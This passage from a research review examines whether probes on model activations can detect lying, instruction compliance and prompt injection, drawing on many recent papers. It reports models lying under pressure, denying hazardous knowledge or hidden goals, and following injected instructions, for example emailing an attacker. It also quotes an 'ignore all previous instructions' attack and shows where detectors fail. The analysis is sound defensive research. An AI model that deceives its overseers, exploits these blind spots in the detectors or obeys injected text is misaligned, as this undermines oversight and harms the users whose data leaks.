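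The R² of 0.98 is not independent evidence about how the model represents lying. With this choice of Σ, the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples. If the probe trained on a dataset classifies it almost perfectly, another probe with closely matching scores will also do well there.

The ordinary cosine similarity was close to zero for most pairs of probes, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. Studies that found truth directions nearly perpendicular across tasks may therefore have overstated how separate the underlying representations are.

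The researchers also compared chat models with the base models they were trained from. Probes trained on the truth datasets reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. The probes' directions were also further apart in the chat models. Two Qwen models showed a similar gap in direction, but only when training penalized large probe weights more strongly. Ying and colleagues suggest that this rearrangement may explain why chat models flatter users more, but the experiment shows only that the two changes occur together.

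#### What joint training recovers

A probe trained on all the domains performed about as well on each as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that domain-general truth directions exist, but that training a probe on one domain does not recover them.

The test held out examples but not domains, so the result shows how well the pooled probe fits domains it was trained on. For example, its training data included labeled cases of sycophancy, one of the domains it was tested on. The probe can't be detecting literal truth alone, because lies are false statements in most of the data but true statements in the expectation-inverted set. It might be detecting a single variable for honesty, or adding up several narrower signals, as the toy probe with weights (1, 1, 1) did. Ying and colleagues raise the second possibility, suggesting that the general directions may be superpositions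 of domain-specific ones, which would explain why steering along them doesn't help.

The pooled probe's high accuracy also doesn't rule out that the probe is a sum of unrelated directions. Adding ten such directions would reduce the separation by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, but if the separation were very wide to begin with, AUROC might barely fall.

Their erasure experiments don't establish that different kinds of lying share a representation. The researchers trained a pooled probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated the process. The first direction had an accuracy between 0.85 and 1.00 in every domain, and the next four also did well across domains. But several general directions can exist even when the subtypes share nothing. Suppose lies in one domain shift activations by (1, 1, 0, 0) and lies in another by (0, 0, 1, 1). Probes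 with weights (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) are at right angles to each other, and each detects both kinds of lie.

The rest of the erasure evidence suggests partial sharing between domains. After removing the general directions, Ying and colleagues found others that worked in one domain and were close to chance elsewhere. In a separate experiment, they erased all linear information about one truth type and retrained the probes. The retrained probes still classified their own domains perfectly, but now transferred to only some of the remaining domains. A model of overlapping subspaces fitted to these results assigned the most capacity to directions shared by three to six domains. The exact allocation depends on the assumption that a probe's performance adds up across the subspaces it uses, but the selective failures are hard to explain with either one universal variable or ten separate ones.

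The idea that the pooled probe is only a sum of separate directions is much more plausible for some domains than for others. The five truth types must share something, because a probe trained on one works on the rest. Sycophancy in the chat model may share very little with them. A better test would be to train the pooled probe on everything except sycophancy and measure its AUROC on sycophancy. A high AUROC would be evidence of a shared direction, and a chance-level AUROC would suggest that the full pooled probe works on sycophancy because its training data includes it.

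Steering gave weak evidence against the model using a general variable. The researchers steered Llama-8B as it answered 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a plausible wrong answer. Domain-specific directions raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, which increases the ratio by about 5%. The general direction lowered the logarithm by 0.07, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered it further. These effects are small, and a test of factual recall favors directions learned from facts. A direction that tracks whether the model is deceiving someone might not improve its answers to trivia questions.

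### Lies that the transcript does not reveal

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues built a wider test in *Liars' Bench* (2025). They collected lies and honest replies from four open-weight models and sorted the lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie was about, such as the world, the model itself or something in its instructions. Many of the lies can't be identified from the transcript alone. For example, if a model says it doesn't know how to do something dangerous, a reader has to know whether it does to tell if it is lying. The researchers try to find out what the model knows by asking it the same thing under neutral conditions.

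Cooney and colleagues report that both families of detector they reviewed, including probes like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of the benchmark's settings. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports that one probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on denials of hazardous knowledge.

Moustafa and colleagues trained linear probes on a separate collection of ordinary lies and applied them to four of the settings, using activations from about two thirds of the way through Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. For comparison, they trained new probes on half of each setting's data and tested them on the other half.

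| Setting | The lie | AUROC of the transferred probe | AUROC of a probe trained on the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Claims the opposite of how it normally describes itself | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | Denies knowing the user's gender after training that instilled it | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | Picks a wrong answer when a question has a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.82 |
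| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Denies knowing something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

Reversing the probe's scores would turn the AUROC of 0.13 into 0.87, but an operator would need labeled examples of these denials to know the scores needed reversing. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents direct fabrications and false denials of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. A simpler possibility is that the probe gives confident, detailed claims high scores for lying and cautious responses low ones. A denial would then score as honest whether or not it was true.

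The last column does not prove that the model represents all four lies clearly. Those probes used activations from after a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive, so their inputs differed from those of the transferred probes. In the knowledge-report setting, every lie is also a denial, so a probe might score well just by recognizing denials.

Pooling several kinds of lie in the training data didn't solve the problem. Moustafa and colleagues compared training on fabrications, omissions or exaggerations alone with training on all three. The mixture was not the best option in any setting, and it was the worst on average at the earlier of the two layers they tested. These three kinds of lie may not have overlapped enough with lies told under pressure.

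Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found the same pattern when they trained probes on the benchmark's own instructed lies. Their probes were small neural networks, so the failure isn't limited to linear probes. With the most data and access to the model's internals, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on new examples of instructed lying and 0.67 on other kinds. On harm-pressure choice, the probes performed at chance for both Llama and Mistral.

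More training data sometimes made transfer worse. Performance on other kinds of lies held steady up to about 560 training transcripts and then declined slightly, while performance on instructed lies kept improving. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes were fitting more closely to features of the training setting, perhaps including traces of the system prompt that told the model to lie. An operator who tested only on instructed lies would see the detector improve and have no reason to stop adding data.

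Bad labels explain part of the poor performance. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for the harm-pressure choices made by Llama-3.3-70B. It disagreed with the key on 34% of the examples labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled as honest. If every disagreement reflected a wrong label, a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.77. That is still well above a probe at chance, and wrong labels can't account for the reversed scores on denials.

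More varied training may eventually overcome some of these failures. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data, mostly with lies that contradict something earlier in the conversation. They tested the probes on two models that each denied having a particular hidden goal. Only one was lying, and a probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995. That probe was a small transformer that combines information from many layers and tokens, so the result doesn't show how much a linear probe would gain from the same data.

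### Lies with and without an instruction

Most of the training sets above contain lies that the model was instructed to tell. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) tests how well probes transfer between these lies and those a model tells on its own.

Each prompt gave Llama-3.1-70B a situation, a fact and a question about the fact. In the instructed version, the prompt also included an instruction to answer honestly, to fabricate or to omit information. The spontaneous version supplied only a motive. For example, the model compiles a factory's safety records, and reporting an injury would bring heavy fines. A language model judged which of the spontaneous replies were deceptive, and it agreed with a human rater on more than 80% of the 120 replies checked.

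The probes transferred well in both directions, but not equally well.

| Training lies | Test lies | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.918 |

Luikham trained the instructed probe in the last row on the final token of the prompt and applied it to the tokens of the reply. This was the best of several arrangements tried for this direction of transfer, so the result is a little optimistic.

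Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so probes trained on them have to learn something more general. Another explanation is that instructed lies are easier to detect. The probe directions for the two settings had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. At a cosine of 0.5 and with even noise, a probe applied to the other setting keeps half of the separation. If instructed lies start with a very large separation, half of it is still enough to classify almost all of them, whereas spontaneous lies may start with too little for half to be enough. This would produce the asymmetry even if neither probe were more general.

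The instructed probes could not reliably tell one kind of spontaneous lie from another. When Luikham trained them to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty, they correctly identified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, but more than 99% of honest replies. The instructed and spontaneous settings seem to share something closer to deception in general than to particular ways of deceiving.

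Another experiment found much worse transfer to spontaneous lies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a detector that separated instructed lies from truthful replies almost perfectly. At its operating threshold, it flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from a 70-billion-parameter one. The paper describes the missed lies as subtle. Luikham's scenarios gave the model an explicit fact to hide and a strong reason to hide it, and he kept replies that the judge could classify clearly. Both choices probably made the lies in his experiment easier to detect.

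Luikham's steering results are stronger evidence of a common mechanism than those of Ying and colleagues. On a 100-point scale of fabrication, replies to the spontaneous prompts averaged 6.2 without steering. Adding a direction learned from instructed fabrication raised the average to 84.8, whereas adding the direction learned from spontaneous fabrication raised it to only 45.9. Subtracting the instructed direction turned about 97% of the originally fabricated replies into honest ones. However, few scenarios produced fabricated replies, and random directions also made 35% of those replies honest.

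However, the mechanism may not be a single direction. Luikham took the most effective steering directions from the last token of the prompt, where the cosines between the instructed and spontaneous directions were only 0.05 and 0.01. Those cosines were measured at layer 35, while the steering was applied at layers 19 to 32, where the directions may have been closer. If they were nearly perpendicular in those layers too, two largely separate directions could each make the model deceive, and erasing one would not necessarily stop the other from doing so.

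## Experiments on ordinary instruction following

Compliance with an instruction is often easier to label than lying, because a short program can count words or test whether a reply is valid JSON, while labeling a lie requires establishing what the model knew. IFEval, a standard benchmark, contains 25 types of instruction that code can verify, according to *The Compliance Gap* (2026). Researchers can use such instructions to test whether a model has one internal signal for compliance or a separate one for each type of instruction.

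### A direction that predicts compliance

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, reported a direction in the model's representation of the prompt that predicts whether the response will follow the instructions. They called it the instruction-following dimension. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

Each prompt combined a task, such as writing a résumé, with an instruction about how to do it, such as including a certain keyword. The researchers paired the same tasks with several types of instruction, so they could hold out either tasks or instruction types from training. The probe worked on unseen tasks but failed on unseen types of instruction, so by this test the "dimension" is not a general signal for compliance.

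Steering the representations along this direction increased compliance more than random changes did, without making the responses worse, which suggests that the model uses something along it. But Heo and colleagues also found that the direction was more closely related to how a prompt was phrased than to how difficult the task or instruction was. It may track whether a prompt is phrased in a way the model handles well, rather than a decision to comply.

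### Specialist and general probes on nine tasks

In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) looked for a universal compliance signal in three fairly small models. Their nine tasks were to write a given number of characters or words, produce JSON, include or avoid a word, and match a requested topic, sentiment, or level of toxicity or formality. They trained a specialist probe for each task to distinguish right responses from wrong ones, and a general probe on all nine tasks.

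| Model | Parameters | Specialists' accuracy | Average of the nine | General probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.60–0.84 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.66–0.84 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.69–0.82 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The general probe scored higher than the weakest specialist in every model, but it trailed the specialists' average by 4 to 8 points. The average is the fairer comparison because the general probe covered both the easy and hard tasks.

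These figures understate the gap because they average over all layers and three kinds of token: the markers between prompt and response, the response itself, and the marker that ends it. Probes on the first kind performed at chance. A probe that was perfect on the other two would average (0.5 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.83, about what the best specialists scored. If we assume exactly 0.5 on the first kind and weight the three equally, Gemma's specialists average about 0.88 on the other two and its general probe 0.77. In the layer-by-layer comparison, the general probe also fell short of the specialists' peak accuracy.

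Probes transferred unevenly between tasks. Llama's topic probe reached 0.78–0.87 on sentiment and word exclusion, while some other probes worked on little besides their own task. The general probe was trained on all nine tasks, so its results don't show how well it would do on a task outside its training set.

### Removing one task's directions from another

Rocchetti and Ferrara also used iterative nullspace projection, which removes the information that linear probes can use for one task and measures how much a probe for another task suffers. It resembles the repeated erasure that Ying and colleagues applied to truth. To test whether a topic probe depends on sentiment, the procedure is:

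1. Train a linear classifier on the sentiment activations and record its weights, w₁.
2. Remove the part of each activation that lies along w₁.
3. Train another classifier on what is left, record its weights, w₂, and remove that direction too.
4. Repeat until a new classifier's test accuracy falls below 0.55.
5. Remove all the recorded directions from the topic activations and test the original topic probe on them.

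The recorded directions span what is called the row space, and the activations that remain lie in the null space. The damage to the topic probe is

normalized drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 0.5)

A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 gives a drop of 0.5, meaning that the probe has lost half its advantage over guessing.

Most pairs of tasks had little effect on each other, and the larger effects were often not mutual. In Llama, the topic probe depended on the directions for sentiment and word exclusion. In Gemma, the topic and word-count probes depended on several other tasks.

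A one-way effect can occur even if neither skill relies on the other. Suppose the procedure removes two directions for sentiment but only one of those two for topic. Removing the sentiment directions would ruin the topic probe, but removing the topic direction would leave the sentiment probe with one direction to use. The models never generated text from the altered activations, so although Rocchetti and Ferrara call the test causal, it measures whether probes overlap and gives no direct evidence of what the model uses.

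Removing the general probe's directions barely affected most specialists. In the toy model of obeyed requests, erasing (1, 1, 1) leaves each specialist with two thirds of its signal. It also gives the obeyed requests the same average activation as harmless email, so logistic regression finds no further direction to remove and the procedure stops. We'd therefore expect this result if the general probe merely adds up separate signals, but it could also occur if the model had a shared signal as well as a separate one for each task.

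### Reading a response or deciding to comply

Probe accuracy was about 0.5 before the response began, rose to 0.85–0.95 during it, and peaked at the end. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models monitor their compliance as they write instead of planning it.

The experiment can't show an absence of planning, because the models were reading finished responses rather than writing their own. The researchers collected responses from four language models and from existing text collections, then ran each model over a prompt followed by one of these responses. A wrong response was typically a right response to another version of the prompt, such as a 20-word sentence after a request for five words. The same prompt could therefore precede either a right or a wrong response. Attention only carries information forward, so the model's activations before the response can't indicate which kind follows.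 Probes on those activations would perform at chance even if the model plans every sentence it writes.

The later signal is also ambiguous, because a model may represent that a supplied sentence is too long without having any variable for its own decision to comply.

How the data were constructed may also explain some of the differences between tasks. For sentiment, toxicity and formality, the prompt names one of two options, and a response is correct if it matches that option. This is an exclusive-or problem, because a positive review is correct for one prompt and incorrect for the other. A linear probe can therefore succeed only if the model has already compared the request with the text. Accuracy on these tasks was fairly low and peaked in later layers. On character counts, however, probes exceeded 0.9 within the first layers. That seems too early for a model to have compared a length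 with a request, so something else in the text, such as its source, may have revealed the label.

It is unclear whether these results would hold for larger models. Llama, the largest of the three, had the smallest gap between general and specialist probes. The directions of its specialist probes also responded less to ordinary text written without an instruction, while Qwen's often responded more to such text than to the task responses. Rocchetti and Ferrara think larger models organize separate skills better rather than develop a more unified signal, but three models from three families are too few to settle this.

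### When the system prompt and the user disagree

Conflicting instructions test decisions better, because the model writes its own response and has to choose which instruction to follow. Usually, the user's instructions conflict with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions.

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to write at least ten sentences and fewer than five. From the last token of the prompt, the probe predicted whether the response would obey the first instruction, the second or neither, with an average AUROC above 0.89 across the three outcomes. Information about the outcome was therefore available before the response began, which the supplied responses could not have shown.

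However, such a probe might be recognizing the two instructions rather than detecting a decision between them. Zeng cites earlier work in which models favored longer outputs or lowercase text regardless of who asked for them. In those cases, recognizing the instructions could be enough to predict which one the model would follow.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tried to measure how much this matters. They wrote 41 pairs of conflicting instructions about format, wording and style, and put each instruction in the system prompt in some trials and the user's message in others. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts. On a sample with equal numbers of each outcome, a linear probe at the last token of the prompt predicted which instruction the model would follow with a balanced accuracy of 0.97. A classifier given only the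 pair, which instruction was in the system prompt and how each was phrased reached 0.80.

The remaining 17 points may not come from a signal of who will win. Suppose a model always prefers plain English to JSON. It will obey the system prompt when the system prompt asks for plain English, and the user when the user does. The baseline classifier added up a separate weight for each feature, so it couldn't represent an outcome that depends on the combination of instruction pair and order. A probe could read this combination from activations if the model had already computed it. A baseline with a separate weight for every combination would be a fairer comparison.

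The transfer results give less support to a general signal. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on one category of conflict and tested them on others. Balanced accuracy averaged 0.50 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.56 on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Probes tested on the same category they were trained on averaged only 0.68 and 0.65, although probes trained on all the conflicts peaked at 0.95 and 0.93. Much of that higher accuracy may come from recognizing which conflict is present. Token position may also contribute, since Qwen's peak was at the last token of the response, when the text already shows which side won.

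#### Steering toward the system prompt

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then steered Llama on four of the conflicts. They trained a probe on each conflict and averaged the four directions. Adding this average increased the share of coherent responses that followed the system prompt from 13% to 53%. At a somewhat lower strength, the average reached 40%, while the individual directions reached only 11–26%. The direction that best separated the outcomes across the four conflicts steered poorly, reaching only 16%.

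The four conflicts give mixed evidence that the average works because the individual probes each imperfectly capture a shared variable. Two of the conflicts responded to steering in only one arrangement. When the system prompt asked for plain English and the user asked for JSON, steering made the model follow the system prompt 85% of the time. When the roles were reversed, compliance with the system prompt stayed near zero. The conflict over verb tense was similarly one-sided. In these cases, the direction may favor one format over the other. The conflicts over list style and opening words responded in both arrangements, which is better evidence that something about following the system prompt is shared.

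Zeng compared conflicts between system and user with conflicts framed by social cues, such as a chief executive disagreeing with an intern. The probe directions for these two kinds of conflict had cosines between −0.02 and 0.03, while the directions for different social cues had cosines of 0.10–0.13 with each other. This is weak evidence of separate signals, because the work on truthfulness showed that probes at nearly right angles can still transfer well.

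Zeng steered the model by adding the difference between its average activations for social-consensus prompts and system–user prompts. On a question about the capital of China, this shortened the answer whether the system prompt or the user had asked for brevity. Zeng interprets this as stronger instruction following regardless of role, but a general tendency of the added vector to shorten answers would also explain it.

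### Linear to read, nonlinear in effect

A model also has to represent what an instruction asks for, and a linear probe can read this accurately. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) used 200 paraphrases of each of several instructions, such as to give an adjective's antonym or comparative form. A linear probe on the activation at the instruction's last token identified the task more than 98% of the time. The experiments used OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

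To see how the model used these activations, the researchers copied the activation at an instruction's last token into a run where a filler token replaced the instruction. They then measured how far the correct answer rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. Inserting activations at two layers at once raised the answer by more than the sum of the rises from inserting each alone.

Some of this effect could come from how Bigoulaeva and colleagues scored the ranking. They used the reciprocal of the rank, so moving from 100th to 10th gains 0.09, while moving from 10th to first gains 0.90. Two equal pushes could therefore look far more powerful together than apart. But the effect also appeared in the model's raw scores for the answer, which don't have this problem.

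The experiment concerns which task the model should do, so it doesn't show whether the model represents compliance nonlinearly. But it does give another reason why adding or removing a direction at a single layer might have little effect, even if a probe can easily detect that direction.

The mechanism can also vary with how a prompt conveys a task. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts that described a task with prompts that showed examples of it. For each kind of prompt, it identified the 20 attention heads (separate units of the attention mechanism) that contributed most. In Llama-3.1-8B, only four heads were on both lists. That is still about ten times the overlap expected if both lists were drawn at random from the model's 1,024 heads, so the mechanisms are partly shared. *Weight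 Patching* (2026) similarly found that six IFEval tasks shared an overall organization but few top heads and neurons.

### Detecting compliance with an unseen type of instruction

An operator shouldn't expect a probe trained on some types of instruction to detect compliance with a new type. Heo and colleagues, Rocchetti and Ferrara, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues used different data and defined compliance differently, but all found weak or uneven transfer between types. A pooled probe can still detect compliance with the types in its training data, though somewhat less accurately than probes specialized for each type.

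Related instructions may be an exception, but it's hard to know in advance which ones a model treats as related. When Rocchetti and Ferrara grouped tasks by the similarity of their row spaces, character count was in the same group as word count and JSON in Gemma but in a group by itself in Llama. The operator would need labeled examples of a new instruction type to find out whether an old probe works on it.

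A few such examples might sometimes be enough to fix the probe. As with the denials that Cooney and colleagues tested, a probe with a balanced accuracy near 0.5 may still rank most responses correctly and only need a new threshold. The near-chance results for conflicts between instructions could reflect either a poorly placed threshold or a complete failure to transfer. An AUROC for each pair of categories would distinguish the two.

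Labels are easiest to get for instructions that code can check, such as replying in valid JSON, but a probe is least useful there because the operator can run the code instead. *The Compliance Gap* points out that the final text doesn't reveal whether a model followed an instruction to read each file individually. Records of which files the agent opened could provide labels in that case, but an instruction to consider every argument before answering leaves no such record. Transfer from checkable instructions would be most valuable for instructions of that kind, but none of these experiments tested it. With injected instructions, the attacker chooses the type, so a detector has to work on types its designers didn't anticipate.

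## Experiments on injected instructions: present, recognized, followed

Suppose a web page contains an instruction for an email assistant to forward last month's emails. The assistant is exposed to the instruction if the page is in its input, recognizes the instruction if it registers that it didn't come from its owner, and follows the instruction if it forwards the emails. An assistant can follow an instruction it recognized as injected, or ignore one it never recognized, so a detector that works for exposure, recognition or following may fail for the others.

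The presence of an injection is the easiest to label, because whoever builds the test knows where the injections are. To label whether the model followed an injection, researchers have to run the model and judge what it did. They can only infer whether the model recognized the injection, usually from its written reasoning or its answers to questions.

### Comparing activations before and after reading

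Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, built an early detector called TaskTracker. It takes the last token's activation after the model has read only the user's request, takes it again after the model has also read the external text, and subtracts:

Δ = h(request + text) − h(request)

Ordinary text shouldn't change what the model takes its task to be, but an injected instruction might. Both inputs end with a prompt for the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, which is meant to draw out information about the task. A check on Mistral 7B suggested that this prompt wasn't necessary.

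The researchers trained linear probes on Δ using encyclopedia paragraphs, half of them with a harmless task inserted, such as a trivia question. They tested the probes on inserted coding tasks, malicious requests and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), none of which were in the training data. The probes transferred to these new kinds of task, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 at the best layers of six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters.

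A harder test used clean paragraphs that contained the same questions as the injections but phrased them as part of the prose ("you may be wondering..."). On Phi-3 3.8B, the AUROC was 0.58 at layer 7 and about 0.99 from layer 15 on. The later layers apparently distinguish a question addressed to the model from one mentioned in the text.

It is less clear whether the signal is related to following the injected instructions. Abdelnabi and colleagues also trained a small neural network to measure how far the external text had moved the activations. The distances were comparable whether or not the model went on to execute the injected task. But when Mixtral 8x7B was asked to summarize chat logs full of instructions, the average distance was 1.15 when the prompt only said that the text was a conversation, and 0.54 when the prompt firmly told the model to ignore any instructions in it. For comparison,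 clean text averaged 0.55 and injected text 1.57.

Abdelnabi and colleagues take the chat-log result to mean that the method detects instructions the model is likely to attend to. That is hard to reconcile with the similar distances for executed and ignored tasks. Another possibility is that the firm prompt warns the model about the instructions before it reads them, so reading them changes the activation less. The researchers say it is unclear what the activations capture.

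### Exposure in agents that use tools

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied exposure to injected instructions in agents, models that act through tools such as email or banking services. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides instructions in tool outputs. Four sets of tasks, four system prompts and six attack templates gave 92 usable combinations. The templates included the word "TODO" followed by the attacker's goal, and a fake message from the user.

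At each turn, the researchers applied a linear probe to the activation just before the model began to respond. They labeled a turn positive if the latest tool result contained an injection, regardless of what the model did next. They trained the probe on eight of the combinations. The strictest test used 16 others whose tasks, system prompts and attack templates were all absent from training.

On this test, the AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979 across eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. For the largest, Kimi-K3, it is 0.977 in the main text and 0.960 in an appendix. The researchers chose each model's layer by its score on the same test, so the figures are slightly optimistic. Still, a probe trained on just one combination reached 0.944 on the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. A Qwen3-8B probe trained in English reached 0.940 in Chinese, and one trained on AgentDojo reached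 0.965 on a mixture of two other benchmarks.

This transfer is much better than most probes for lying or ordinary compliance achieved. Exposure to an injected instruction may be a more uniform category, because each positive example contains a command where data would normally appear, whatever the attacker wants. However, a probe could also rely on traces of how researchers insert the commands.

Safety training doesn't seem to be the source of the signal. Dong and colleagues ran the same data through two Qwen models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants, and new probes reached 0.964 and 0.945. Tracking when a text switches from describing something to giving orders may already help a model predict documents.

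#### What the exposure probe reads

To find out what the probes were detecting, the researchers wrote 128 candidate explanations, such as "Prompt-injection risk is present." They had each model choose between a statement and its opposite at the start of its reasoning, and recorded the probability it gave to the statement. Each explanation then received a score:

score = √( |ρ| · max(0, 2A − 1) )

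Here ρ is the rank correlation between the model's answers and the probe's scores, and A is the AUROC of those answers for detecting exposure. An explanation scores well only if the model's answers about it both correlate with the probe's scores and predict exposure.

The plain statement that injection risk is present ranked between 3rd and 87th among the explanations. The best explanation for Qwen3-8B was that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. For GPT-oss-20B, it was that a tool result appeared to contain malicious instructions, and for Kimi-K3, that the model was at risk of following embedded instructions over the user's task. Dong and colleagues conclude that models can support the same detection task through different cues.

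Some of these differences in rank reflect only small differences in score. On Kimi-K3, the plain statement ranked fourth, with 0.673 against a top score of 0.706. On Gemma-4-31B, it ranked 87th and the gap was wider, at 0.464 against 0.668. Asking a model whether it sees an injection may also prompt a judgment it wouldn't otherwise make.

Attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on three of the models and 13.6% on the other five. In the three more resistant models, the best explanation concerned the model's own planned response. Dong and colleagues suggest that an exposure signal protects a model when the signal is tied to planning the next action, though a pattern across eight models could have many other causes.

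### Registering an injection without resisting it

A probe can detect exposure to an injected instruction very well even when the model obeys it. Dong and colleagues had GPT-5.4 examine Qwen3-8B's reasoning and next action in 634 turns where the model had just read an injection and the probe had flagged it. In 30.9% of the turns, the model didn't mention any risk in its reasoning. In 47.0%, it recognized the risk but didn't defend itself successfully. It made an explicit defensive judgment and acted safely in only 22.1%.

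These turns came from settings chosen because attacks often succeed there, so the percentages aren't typical. The model can also fail to defend itself without following the injected instructions, and many attacks failed without the model ever reasoning its way out of them. When the model did defend itself at a turn, the attack ultimately failed 92.9% of the time, but those turns made up less than half of the turns from failed attacks.

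The researchers then used the probe to trigger a defense. Whenever its score passed 0.5, they started the model's reasoning with a short passage saying that it had just seen untrusted content and must not carry out tasks from it. On the hardest settings, this reduced the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B. Inserting the passage at every turn was about as effective against attacks on Qwen3-8B, but it lowered the completion rate on clean tasks from 65.6% to 54.3%. When they inserted it only after the score passed 0.5, the rate was 69.1%. An exposure probe can therefore be useful to an operator even if it cannot predict whether the model will obey.

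Even with the passage in place, the model sometimes recognized the injected instruction and still followed it. In one run, the user wanted a French restaurant in Paris that was open on Sundays. The model began its reasoning with the warning, picked a suitable restaurant, and then emailed its notes to the attacker's address.

#### Why a success label can mislead

Dong and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B probes to predict whether the attack would eventually succeed. These reached an AUROC of 0.825–0.891 on the held-out sets, compared with 0.959–0.976 for exposure. The test data included turns with no injection, which make success look easier to predict than it is. The success scores therefore don't establish that the activations encode following fairly well.

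Take 100 turns, of which 82 contain no injection, 14 contain one that the model ignores and 4 contain one that it follows. Suppose a score detects exposure perfectly but has no information about following. It ranks each followed injection above all 82 clean turns and ties with the 14 ignored ones. Counting a tie as half,

AUROC = (82 + 7) / 96 ≈ 0.93

This is higher than the actual success probes reached, even without any signal for whether the model follows the injected instruction. The real labels are also harder to predict than those in the example, because an attack's final outcome can depend on later turns. Tests of whether the model follows injected instructions therefore have to use injected inputs alone.

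### Successful and failed attacks

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, came close to such a test. They gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it 2,000 attacks each and had a language model judge whether each response materially did what the attacker asked. Attacks succeeded 800 times on Qwen and 569 times on Gemma. They then measured how well five internal signals separated successful attacks, and separately failed attacks, from 1,000 harmless prompts.

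PIShield is a linear probe on the prompt's last token, trained to distinguish injected prompts from clean ones. J-Lens translates activations into vocabulary words, which can reveal concepts related to an attack. Attention Tracker measures how much certain attention heads shift attention away from the user's instruction. The role measure estimates how closely the model's internal representation of the external text resembles that of a system prompt. The fifth signal is Dong and colleagues' exposure probe. Gupta and Tembey adapted all five to a common prompt format, so the results don't rank the original methods.

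| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role measure | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and Attention Tracker have nearly the same AUROC on all the Qwen attacks together (0.793 and 0.794), but they tend to fail on different attacks. PIShield does worst on the attacks that do damage, while Attention Tracker mostly misses attacks that the model would have resisted anyway.

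Gupta and Tembey explain the reversal by distinguishing whether the model recognizes an instruction as suspicious from whether the instruction influences its response. One failed attack was an instruction to ignore all previous instructions and reveal the hidden system prompt. This attack is obvious, so a probe trained to detect injections should give it a high score, and the model can easily refuse it. One successful attack was a request for likely administrator web addresses, written as an internal note in a support ticket about travel expenses. The model supplied them and added some default passwords. The model may represent a subtle request like this less clearly as an attack, but to obey it, the model has to use information from the external text, which is close to what Attention Tracker measures.

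This account fits PIShield and Attention Tracker well but is harder to apply to the exposure probe. That probe was also trained on labels for whether an injection was present, and it reads the model's state just before the response, much as PIShield does. Yet it separates successful attacks better than failed ones. The difference between these two probes can't come simply from one having learned to detect an injection's presence and the other its influence. They were trained on different data, so they may have learned different directions for nearly the same label.

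How the researchers built the attacks may explain part of the pattern on Gemma. They added a directive to some failed attacks, telling the model to treat the embedded instruction as the controlling request, and kept the variants that succeeded. These variants make up 41% of Gemma's successful attacks but only 7% of Qwen's, so a signal that responds to the added wording would seem to track success, especially on Gemma. This fits the exposure probe, whose advantage on successful attacks is 0.24 on Gemma and only 0.06 on Qwen. Attention Tracker's advantage is about 0.25 on both models, so the added wording is less likely to explain it.

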